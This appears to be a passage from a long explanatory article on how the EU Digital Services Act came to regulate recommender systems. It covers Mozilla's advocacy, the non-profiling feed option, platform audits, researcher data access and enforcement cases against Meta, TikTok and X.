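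Mozilla also asked policymakers to protect researchers who collect data without a platform's permission, as Mozilla itself had done with RegretsReporter. It proposed "safe harbor" rules that would stop platforms from blocking research tools or threatening the people who use them. Article 40 does not include this protection. Facebook had threatened legal action against the Ad Observatory over this kind of research.

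### A feed without profiling

Mozilla recommended that platforms let people replace personalised recommendations with chronological, contextual or search-based ones. A contextual recommendation is based on what the person is looking at now; for example, someone watching a cookery video is shown another one. Mozilla also said that platforms should not require people to accept personalised recommendations in order to use the service.

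Draft Article 29 required platforms to describe any options they might have created for adjusting their recommendations, "including at least one option which is not based on profiling". Schwemer read this as a duty to offer an option without profiling, which was probably the intention, but a company could have argued that it only had to describe the options it had chosen to create.

Article 38 of the final law explicitly requires very large platforms to provide at least one option without profiling for each of their recommender systems. The law's definition of a recommender system includes search results, so on YouTube the duty covers the search page as well as the home page and the "Up next" panel. The published version of the *Digital Services Act* also applies the duty to very large search engines, which the Council's print had omitted from this article. Article 27 requires platforms to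 let users switch between the available options directly from the part of the site where the recommendations appear.

The law does not require the alternative to be chronological or to meet any standard of quality. A list of the most-watched videos in the user's country would comply, and so would a list in random order. A platform that earns more from its personalised feed has little reason to make the alternative attractive. EDRi has since filed a complaint about how YouTube provides its alternative.

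A larger dispute was over whether personalisation should be on by default. In its study, Mozilla asked only for an opt-out, so personalisation would stay on until a user switched it off. According to Schwemer, the data protection supervisor wanted profiling off until the user chose it. It based this on the principles in EU data protection law that companies should protect privacy by default and collect no more personal data than they need. The Panoptykon Foundation agreed with the supervisor.

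EDRi urged members of the Parliament to support amendments 130, 1518 and 1690, which would have switched profiling off by default. Penfrat compared recommender systems to medicines, which people can trust without checking the chemical formula. On this view, a right to opt out mainly helps people who know it exists and have time to find the setting. EDRi also wanted to stop platforms from using manipulative design to push people back towards profiling.

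Penfrat's figures on what people choose are about advertising. When Apple began asking iPhone users whether apps could track them, 96% refused. In a YouGov poll in Germany and France, 57% of respondents did not want companies to use their personal data to target them with any advertisements. These figures are good evidence that many people dislike tracking and will refuse it if the choice is easy. They are weaker evidence of what people want from recommendations, because people may dislike a personalised advertisement and still want YouTube to remember which musicians they like.

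The main argument against switching profiling off by default is that personalisation is useful, as Penfrat conceded for some cases. YouTube has far more videos than anyone could browse, and a single list for everyone could show very few of them. Small channels and minority interests would probably lose the most. Schwemer also cites research by Natali Helberger and colleagues, who criticised the draft for neglecting the benefits of recommender systems, such as showing people a wider range of news.

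A feed without profiling would not necessarily be safer either. Mozilla found that regretted videos gained views faster than the other videos its volunteers watched, so a feed based on popularity might promote more of them. Turning profiling off by default would protect people's data and prevent a system from identifying who is susceptible to conspiracy theories. Its effect on harmful recommendations overall would depend on what replaced the personalised feed.

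The proposal failed, and the final law lets platforms choose the default as long as they offer an option without profiling. Legislators were stricter about advertising. Platforms cannot target advertisements using profiling based on sensitive data, such as a person's health or religion, and they cannot use any profiling to target advertisements at people they know to be minors.

EDRi cited Mozilla's study in its case for regulating recommender systems, in a document written for members of the Parliament in October 2021. EDRi wrote that the study had documented people's experiences of the "rabbit hole" effect, which is more than the study's data could show.

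### Who deserves the credit

People other than Geurkink usually spoke for Mozilla on the law. When the Commission published the draft, Raegan MacDonald, Mozilla's head of public policy, was encouraged that the draft included many of the organisation's recommendations. MacDonald first discussed the rules on advertising, then cited YouTube Regrets as an example of why recommender systems needed more transparency.

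Owen Bennett, who had announced the audit discussion, gave Mozilla's response to the Parliament's vote in January 2022, in *European Parliament green-lights crucial new rulebook for Big Tech*. He praised the provisions on advertising, research and risk, but did not mention recommender systems.

Geurkink's part was the campaign and the research. She and McCrosky wrote the 2021 study, to which Bennett and his colleague Maximilian Gahntz contributed, so its policy recommendations cannot be credited to her alone. The study's reference list names her as the author of an unsigned October 2019 post setting out for YouTube what data researchers needed. That post appeared 14 months before the draft law, early enough to have influenced it. The Siegel Family Endowment profile describes YouTube Regrets as "cited in the EU's Digital Services Act". This probably refers to the footnote in the Commission's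 impact assessment, which is a separate document from the Act.

Geurkink's 2019 work and Mozilla's earlier lobbying could have helped persuade the Commission to regulate recommender systems. The 2021 study came too late to do so, because the draft of December 2020 already contained the main parts of all four demands. After that, Mozilla and its allies could only defend those provisions and try to improve them.

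Some of the provisions did need defending. Members of the Parliament's internal market committee proposed almost 2,300 amendments, and EDRi opposed amendment 1702, which it thought would let platforms use trade secrets to avoid meaningful transparency. Article 27 contains no exception for trade secrets. The full Parliament adopted its version of the law by 530 votes to 78, with 80 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs adopt Christel Schaldemose's report on 'DSA' proposal*. With a majority that large, the law probably did not depend on any one organisation's support, though the wording of particular articles might have.

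Mozilla's best claims to have improved the text concern the audit rules and the wider definition of researchers. It asked for both in May 2021, before the Parliament and the Council had settled their positions, and the final law moved towards both requests. Mozilla said it had been "working closely with EU lawmakers" on the draft. But AlgorithmWatch also supported stronger rules for auditors, and EDRi too supported wider access to data, through an amendment covering non-profit and media organisations.

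Politicians claimed credit too. Greens/EFA's *DSA*, an analysis of the committee's text by Geese's political group, lists provisions that the group "successfully pushed through". Geese's place on Mozilla's panel shows that Mozilla had contact with someone who could change the audit rules. Proof that Mozilla influenced those rules would require a draft amendment from Mozilla that matches the adopted wording, or an account from a negotiator who used one.

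## Geurkink's assessment of the law and how it has worked

Geurkink does not seem to have published an overall assessment of the DSA's final text. Her closest remarks, in a November 2025 interview, concern only researchers' access to data under Article 40. Others at Mozilla did assess the text, and their hopes and worries can now be compared with more than three years of practice.

### Mozilla's assessment

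Maximilian Gahntz and Claire Pershan compared the law with the standards in their paper for Mozilla, *Towards Responsible Recommending*. In *Action Recommended* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), they called the DSA the most consequential attempt so far to limit the harm that recommender systems cause. They welcomed its attention to what platforms amplify as well as what they take down. But they thought it was "too early to celebrate", because much depended on how regulators would fill in the details.

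Like the EU's data protection supervisor, they objected to putting explanations in the terms of service. They cited research by the Center for Democracy and Technology finding that users preferred visual, interactive explanations that also let them change the system. They also feared "transparency theater", such as telling users that a video appeared because they had liked similar ones. Experts would need to know what data a system uses and which metrics it optimises. The German public broadcaster ZDF had published formal definitions of the metrics behind its streaming recommendations, so such disclosure is possible, though a public broadcaster probably has less to lose from it than YouTube.

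Gahntz and Pershan considered the non-profiling option too crude because users can only accept or refuse profiling and cannot choose which data the platform uses. They expected platforms to hide the option and wanted regulators to respond by enforcing Article 25, the DSA's ban on manipulative interface design.

They also identified a gain beyond Mozilla's four demands. Platforms must disclose their policies on demotion, which means making a post or video less visible without removing it, and must generally notify users whose content is demoted. This partly meets Mozilla's request that YouTube explain what it does with borderline videos.

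Mozilla was more enthusiastic about YouTube's programme for sharing data with outside researchers, which the company opened because of Article 40(12), the provision on publicly accessible data. In an undated statement from after June 2023, Ashley Boyd, Mozilla's head of global advocacy, called it a "long-awaited milestone in accountability". Mozilla credited the people who had donated data and signed petitions since 2019. The legal duty was probably decisive, since YouTube had released very little data while the campaign relied on persuasion.

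### What the auditors examined

Platforms published the first audit reports at the end of 2024. Three large accounting firms, EY, KPMG and Deloitte, had carried out 17 of the 19 audits.

An auditor has to decide what a rule requires before judging whether a platform complies with it. Holznagel, who read most of the reports, found that EY avoided this step in its audit of Facebook. EY copied the wording of each article as its test and sometimes added Meta's definition of an unclear term. EY's contract with Meta ruled out "opinions of legal interpretation". Meta therefore had considerable influence over the standard EY used to audit it.

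In its rules on recommender systems, for example, the DSA requires that users be able to change their recommendations through a "directly and easily accessible" control, but it does not define that phrase. The table is based on the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, which compares platforms' definitions and auditors' checks.

| Platform and auditor | Platform's definition of "directly and easily accessible" | Auditor's main checks on the non-profiling option |
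|---|---|---|
| Facebook (EY) | Intuitive, reliable and easy-to-find entry points | Questioned management and confirmed that the option existed |
| YouTube (EY) | None | Inspected code and screenshots, and compared results with profiling on and off |
| Pinterest (EY) | A pop-up at first, then a short route through the settings | Inspected documentation and code |
| Snapchat (EY) | Visible, and available to all users | Inspected documentation and code |
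| TikTok (KPMG) | Reachable from the main part of the feed; the rest is redacted | Walked through the service and assessed the option's design |
| X (FTI Consulting) | None | Reviewed documents, but reduced its planned testing for lack of experts |

The Knight-Georgetown Institute considered EY's work on YouTube the most robust, because EY checked whether changing a setting altered the recommendations. Even this test is easy to pass, since an auditor who checks only whether a control has an effect could approve the feedback buttons that Ricks and McCrosky found so weak in 2022.

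EY also added a broad disclaimer to its YouTube report, declining to give any opinion or assurance about how YouTube had designed its algorithms or how it ran and monitored them. It explained that algorithms may not always work as intended and may reproduce their programmers' biases. Holznagel called this a white flag and argued that such doubts are a reason to investigate. EY did inspect code and confirm that the main parameters matched YouTube's public description. But because of the disclaimer, a favourable audit is not evidence that YouTube's recommender avoids promoting harmful videos.

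The Commission's audit rules are partly responsible, since they require tests of algorithms only when the auditor has "reasonable doubts" about compliance. Holznagel thinks the published research and journalism on recommender systems should have given any auditor such doubts.

Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, examined four of the reports more systematically: EY's on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG's on TikTok. They chose three sets of rules that an auditor cannot check from paperwork alone, covering users' control over recommendations, profiling minors for advertising, and using sensitive data to target advertisements. Two of the researchers read all the reports in full. For each platform and set of rules, the team recorded how the auditor had checked compliance, what evidence it cited, which limits it admitted and what it concluded, then compared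 the 12 results.

They found large differences in how auditors tested the same rule. The ban on profiling minors for advertising applies when a platform knows a user's age "with reasonable certainty". For Meta, EY accepted the age users gave, although children can lie about it. For YouTube, EY wrote that the company distinguished minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figure. EY's reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical in their methods and conclusions on recommendations, though the two services differ.

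KPMG was more candid about TikTok. It said it could not establish that users' choices had properly changed their recommendations throughout the audit period, because it lacked evidence on all the changes TikTok had made to its systems. Solarova and colleagues noticed that TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted such limits, while YouTube and Meta received positive ones based on claims with little supporting evidence. If this pattern is general, platforms benefit when auditors do not discuss what they could not check.

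Four reports by two firms are too few to establish that, and TikTok is the only example of the candid approach. The researchers also had only the public versions, so the confidential annexes may contain tests they could not see. Their finding that the published evidence is thin is better supported. They propose that auditors create simulated users and record what the platform recommends to them, similar to what Mozilla asked YouTube to make possible in 2019.

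### X's change of auditor

FTI Consulting's report on X was the harshest of the first round of audits. Albert writes in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that FTI was the only auditor to reach negative conclusions about a platform's management of systemic risks. FTI found basic gaps in X's analysis of how its recommender system, content moderation and advertising affected those risks. X also had a policy of leaving more borderline posts up while limiting their reach. X counted this policy only as a safeguard, but FTI expected it to consider whether the policy also created risks.

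The Commission was already investigating X on these obligations. EY, KPMG and Deloitte generally declined to give conclusions on obligations under investigation, in line with guidance from their industry group, the European Contact Group. They said the Commission might have important evidence they had not seen. Albert suspects they also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them. Either way, the practice leaves no audit conclusion where there is most reason to suspect a breach.

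X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, arguing that the law's requirements were still uncertain and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. For the second round, published in late November 2025, X hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. BDO withheld its conclusions on the matters under investigation.

The timing of X's change of auditor makes it reasonable to suspect that X wanted to escape criticism, but the change alone does not prove it. The DSA permits such changes, and some other EU audit rules require them periodically. The auditor independence rules that Mozilla and AlgorithmWatch had supported restrict fees and other business with the platform, but they do not stop a platform from replacing an auditor whose findings it dislikes.

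### Risk assessments and the Commission's response

Critics mainly complain that the platforms' risk assessments say too little about how the design of their services contributes to harm, and that platforms rarely publish the data, metrics and methods behind their conclusions. The Knight-Georgetown Institute makes both complaints about the assessments and the audits. For example, a platform might report that it has reduced the risk to teenagers without disclosing how many of them its recommender shows videos about self-harm, or whether that number has fallen.

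Auditors mostly checked whether platforms had a documented process. EY inspected the scores YouTube gave to the probability and severity of each risk, but Holznagel could not tell whether EY had questioned them. The auditors say in their defence that the law left them without settled standards. EY wrote in its Facebook report that many obligations needed the company's "own legal determination, benchmark and/or definition of ambiguous terms". This was a fair difficulty in the first year, but FTI faced the same uncertainty and still reached conclusions.

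The Commission has been more willing than most auditors to judge the substance. In February 2026 it issued preliminary findings that TikTok's addictive design broke the DSA, partly because infinite scrolling could put users into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Facebook and Instagram and named highly personalised recommendations among the features Meta had failed to assess adequately.

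The November finding against TikTok is closer to Mozilla's original subject. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the more a person interacts with one type of video, the more TikTok recommends similar ones. The Commission considers this harmful when the videos concern sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own risk assessments, but that investigators concluded it had neither analysed them properly nor introduced adequate safeguards.

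Officials described this as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender. Mozilla argued in 2021 that harm often comes from what a platform shows someone over time, and the Commission's reasoning depends on the same idea. The finding does not settle the older dispute about whether YouTube leads people to political extremism, since it concerns a different platform and a different kind of harm.

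Another case, about scam advertisements, raises doubts about the annual assessments. On 3 December 2026 the Commission found, again provisionally, that Meta had not properly assessed or reduced the risk from these advertisements. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta identified the risk in each of its first four annual reports, but the risk remained largely unchanged.

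The TikTok and Meta findings could still change, because the companies can examine the Commission's evidence and respond before it makes a final decision. But the findings show that the duty to assess risks lets the Commission challenge a recommender's design, even when every video it recommends is lawful.

### Bits of Freedom against Meta

Gahntz and Pershan's warning about hidden options proved accurate. Facebook and Instagram offered feeds without profiling, but Meta did not display the option prominently and returned people to the profiled feed when they closed the app. In April 2025, the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom and other organisations complained to Ireland's regulator. That September, Bits of Freedom sued Meta in Amsterdam, seeking an urgent ruling before the Dutch parliamentary election in October.

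The court ruled against Meta on 2 October. According to Golunova (2025), in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*, it found that Meta had violated Article 27, because several parts of the apps lacked a direct and easy way to choose the feed, and Article 25, because users had to keep repeating their choice. Meta had treated moving to another section as a return to the profiled feed. The judges rejected the idea that opening Reels meant choosing to be profiled again, and thought having to repeat the choice would wear users out.

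Meta had to keep the user's choice when they moved around or reopened the apps and websites. It also had to make the option directly accessible in the places the court had criticised, including Facebook's home page and the Reels sections of both services. The order covered only users in the Netherlands. Meta had two weeks to comply, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day it failed to do so, up to €5 million.

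EY had concluded otherwise in its 2024 audit, reporting that Facebook users could reach their options directly and easily. Holznagel found that EY did not mention the resets as a problem. Meta may have changed parts of the interface between the audit and the trial, but a tester could have discovered the resets in a minute by choosing the feed, closing the app and reopening it.

Meta argued that the Commission and other European regulators should handle the issue, that any order should lapse after the election, and that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. Meta introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, three months after the ruling and six days after an extended deadline, according to Fabbri's *Ineffective by design*. About 4% of users still had the old interface in mid-March, which Meta attributed to bugs and other technical problems.

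Meta also appealed, but withdrew its objections to the substance the day before the hearing and mainly disputed whether the case had been urgent. On 10 March the appeal court upheld the ruling and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Meta then went to the Dutch Supreme Court, where the case was still pending in late August. By then Meta appeared to be complying with all the orders, according to Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026), but the two sides were still discussing whether it had complied on time.

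The case made an existing right usable in one country. Fabbri expects that Meta may restore the old design there if it wins at the Supreme Court. It is also unclear how many people will choose the feed without profiling. In August 2025 the Commission was looking for a contractor to study, among other things, how often users switch to recommendations without profiling. If few people do, the option will have little effect on what the public watches, even if it is easy to find.

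### Data access and Geurkink's view

Mozilla welcomed YouTube's programme, but researchers' experience of Article 40 has been less encouraging. LK Seiling, who coordinates a Berlin project that monitors data access under the DSA, told Hendrix in November 2025 that platforms decide for themselves what counts as publicly accessible data. Researchers usually get totals such as likes and views, and sometimes comments. Platforms have also rejected applicants based outside the EU, although Seiling believes anyone studying systemic risks in the EU is eligible.

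X turned down a European research organisation that wanted to study how voters discussed parties during Germany's elections. The platform demanded extensive documentation, according to Samuel (2025) in *The Future of Platform Research Depends on Collective Action*.

The route to non-public data opened only on 29 October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules came into force. Researchers apply to a national regulator instead of the platform. Ohme and Seiling write in *Finally Access* that researchers can request metrics on recommendations and records of what individual users saw. Seiling expected the first decisions by the end of March 2026 and thought regulators would be cautious, because early mistakes could damage the whole system.

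Enforcement has also brought the online marketplace AliExpress closer to the "safe harbor" that Mozilla wanted for people who collect data themselves. Peter Chapman of the Knight-Georgetown Institute told Hendrix that AliExpress had agreed to change its terms of service to allow research on public data.

In the same interview, Geurkink said Article 40 exists because pressure on platforms to share data voluntarily had failed, which fits her own experience with YouTube. She valued it for giving researchers a right to data they had previously received as a favour, and wanted researchers to stop approaching platforms in the spirit of "mother may I".

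She was less sure that it would work. She thought companies might capture the regulators who handle requests, and she expected them to challenge requests in court on grounds of intellectual property, privacy and legal privilege. She said that if researchers prepared for this, "then it might" work.

She argues that researchers need data access because the technology industry needs a counterweight. She compared it with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, where independent scientists' questions about health and the environment became the basis for regulation. She also defended researchers against government pressure in March 2026, when the Coalition sued over the US visa policy. In a statement quoted by The Daily Signal, she said the policy was meant to "censor researchers into silence".

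In Geurkink's comparison with a polluted river, residents can take a laboratory's results to court because earlier campaigners won the environmental laws that let them do so. She sees platforms' legal threats and account bans as the equivalent of industry's attacks on those campaigners. Bits of Freedom likewise tested Meta's apps and sued, but it examined buttons and menus that anyone could see rather than personalised recommendations. Researchers using Article 40 must apply to the platform or a regulator, whereas residents can fill a bucket from the river without the factory's permission. RegretsReporter was closer to the residents' approach because its volunteers collected the data themselves.
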